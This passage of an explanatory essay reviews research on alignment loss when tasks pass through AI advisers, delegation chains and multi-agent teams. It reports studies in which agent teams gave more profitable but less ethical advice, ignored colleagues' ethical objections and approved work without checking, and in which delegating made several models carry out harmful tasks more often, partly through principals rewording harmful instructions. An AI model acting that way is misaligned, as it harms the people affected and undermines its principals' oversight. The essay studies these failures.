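Even a badly misaligned adviser can improve the guarantee if it errs in a different direction from the others. Suppose the firm in the supplier example can't tell the suppliers apart and asks advisers who can. With B alone, ε is 0.725, so the guarantee is worthless. Adding C doesn't help, because B and C both rate y far above z, while the firm prefers z. An inspector who sees the bad parts values x, y and z at 1, 0 and 1. The inspector alone has an ε of 0.25, which allows a loss of up to 50% of the firm's range. A mix of 26% B and 74%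 inspector has an ε of 0.12, so the firm loses at most 24% of its range (author's own arithmetic).

The theorem assumes a lot about the user, who must know how each model behaves and respond in the best possible way. Collina and colleagues therefore prove two further results. In one, she reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes makes mistakes in her choices. In the other, she evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, much as a firm hires an agent. But the models must still compete for her, and all three results describe equilibria, which real providers may not reach.

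The experiments test how easily a mix can match a user. In the first, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. Two other experiments used people's average film ratings and individual answers to opinion polls. In all three, the best mix was substantially closer to the "human" than any single AI.

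Some improvement is inevitable, because a mix can always put all its weight on the best single AI. The interesting result is how large it was. The poll data are the most convincing, since rewording a prompt produces scattered errors that average out easily (author's own observation). Collina and colleagues also simulated a version of the competition in which the user picks one model. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

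If a principal delegates through a chain of four agents, with a correlation of 0.9 at each hop and unrelated errors, the last agent's utility has a correlation of 0.66 with the principal's. If the four agents instead work side by side, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the principal and unrelated errors, the average of their utilities has a correlation of 0.97 with the principal's. But if all four make the same error, that correlation is 0.9, the same as for a single agent (author's own arithmetic).

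### Organisations of AI agents

Agents that behave well alone may still behave badly as a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model, using the same 12 tasks for both.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a business problem. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the most profitable advice tended to be harmful. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news, where false stories attracted more views, and a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment was expensive. Every task had a score for business results and one for ethics. In the consultancy tasks, a language model graded ethics using Anthropic's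 published constitution for its Claude models.

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agents. Shen and colleagues report that in a task about making a bank's loans more profitable, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent had refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending.

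Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks and refusals scored well on ethics. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

The newer model Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents:

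| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

For news recommendations, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics of single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them didn't change. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but this isn't very reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the teamwork instructions.

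Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. The first was that managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the agents who carried them out ignored any concern outside their own task. This resembles the earlier example in which B delegates only the decision about inspections. The second was poor coordination. When an agent raised an ethical objection, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Reviewers tended to approve work without comparing it with their own.

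The study doesn't show that misalignment grows with each hop. Its consultancies were networks of agents that emailed one another, not chains. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 versions of the consultancy, with different structures and 3 to 16 agents, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on structure or size. Hierarchies scored slightly lower on both ethics and business.

### One hop with harmful tasks

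In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a single hop by giving six language models 49 harmful tasks under three conditions. In the first, one agent received the task directly. In the second, a principal received it and could delegate to a subordinate built on the same model. The third also gave the subordinate simulated tools.

One hop of delegation made some models behave much worse and one behave better. Delegation without tools raised the share of tasks carried out in full for four of the six models. The largest increases were for Qwen3-Max, from 14% to 63%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from 31% to 78%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 20% to 4% because its principals usually refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro's increase and Kimi K2.5's decrease were only two tasks each (author's arithmetic), too few to mean much.

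Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. First, the principals were normally under pressure to get the task done, but the single-agent condition had no such pressure, so the comparison combines the effects of delegation and pressure. Second, the study measures full execution against the instruction that the subordinate received. Principals often removed the harmful part before delegating, so a subordinate that carried out a harmless instruction could count as having executed it in full.

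This matters most for GPT-5. Its share rose from 22% to 37%, but its principals passed on a clearly harmful instruction in only 2% of tasks. Ying and colleagues conclude that the principals hadn't removed the harm completely. The third condition somewhat supports this conclusion, because GPT-5's subordinates made harmful tool calls in 35% of tasks. For DeepSeek, the increase doesn't depend on the definition. Even if every rewritten instruction is counted as harmless, its subordinates fully carried out a harmful one in at least 53% of tasks (author's own arithmetic).

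### What would a test need?

Both experiments measured the agents' behavior but not their objectives. Each compared copies of one model. GPT-5, for example, fully executed 22% of the harmful tasks alone but 61% as the subordinate of a more permissive principal. The copies may have had the same objective, with only the structure changing, or the model may pursue different objectives in different roles. The results fit both interpretations, and distinguishing them would require a separate measure of each agent's objective.

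No experiment could refute the worst-case limits themselves, since they are theorems. An experiment could show where real chains fall between the limits and the product, and whether the objectives we measure predict the first principal's losses. It would need to do the following (author's own suggestions):

- Use chains of several lengths, since a single hop can't show whether misalignment grows.
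- Ask every agent to compare the same outcomes, after it has received its instructions and in the role and environment in which it will act.
- Compare the first principal directly with the last agent. With 100 randomly drawn outcomes, the standard error of a correlation of 0.66 is about 0.06, so one could easily distinguish it from −0.23.
- Ask each agent what it thinks the first principal wants, as well as what it would choose itself. If only the first answer is wrong, the problem is communication.
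- Record how much the first principal loses, and how well the last agent could have done by its own standards, to separate misalignment from incompetence.
- Put single agents under the same pressure as chains, and let some of the last agents read the original instructions.

Even then, an agent's measured objectives might not explain what it does. Zhou and Ackerman found that language models with coherent preferences didn't reliably write better when the writing served outcomes they preferred. If the same is true of agents in a chain, a high correlation between the first and last agents' stated preferences would be weak evidence of what the last agent will do.
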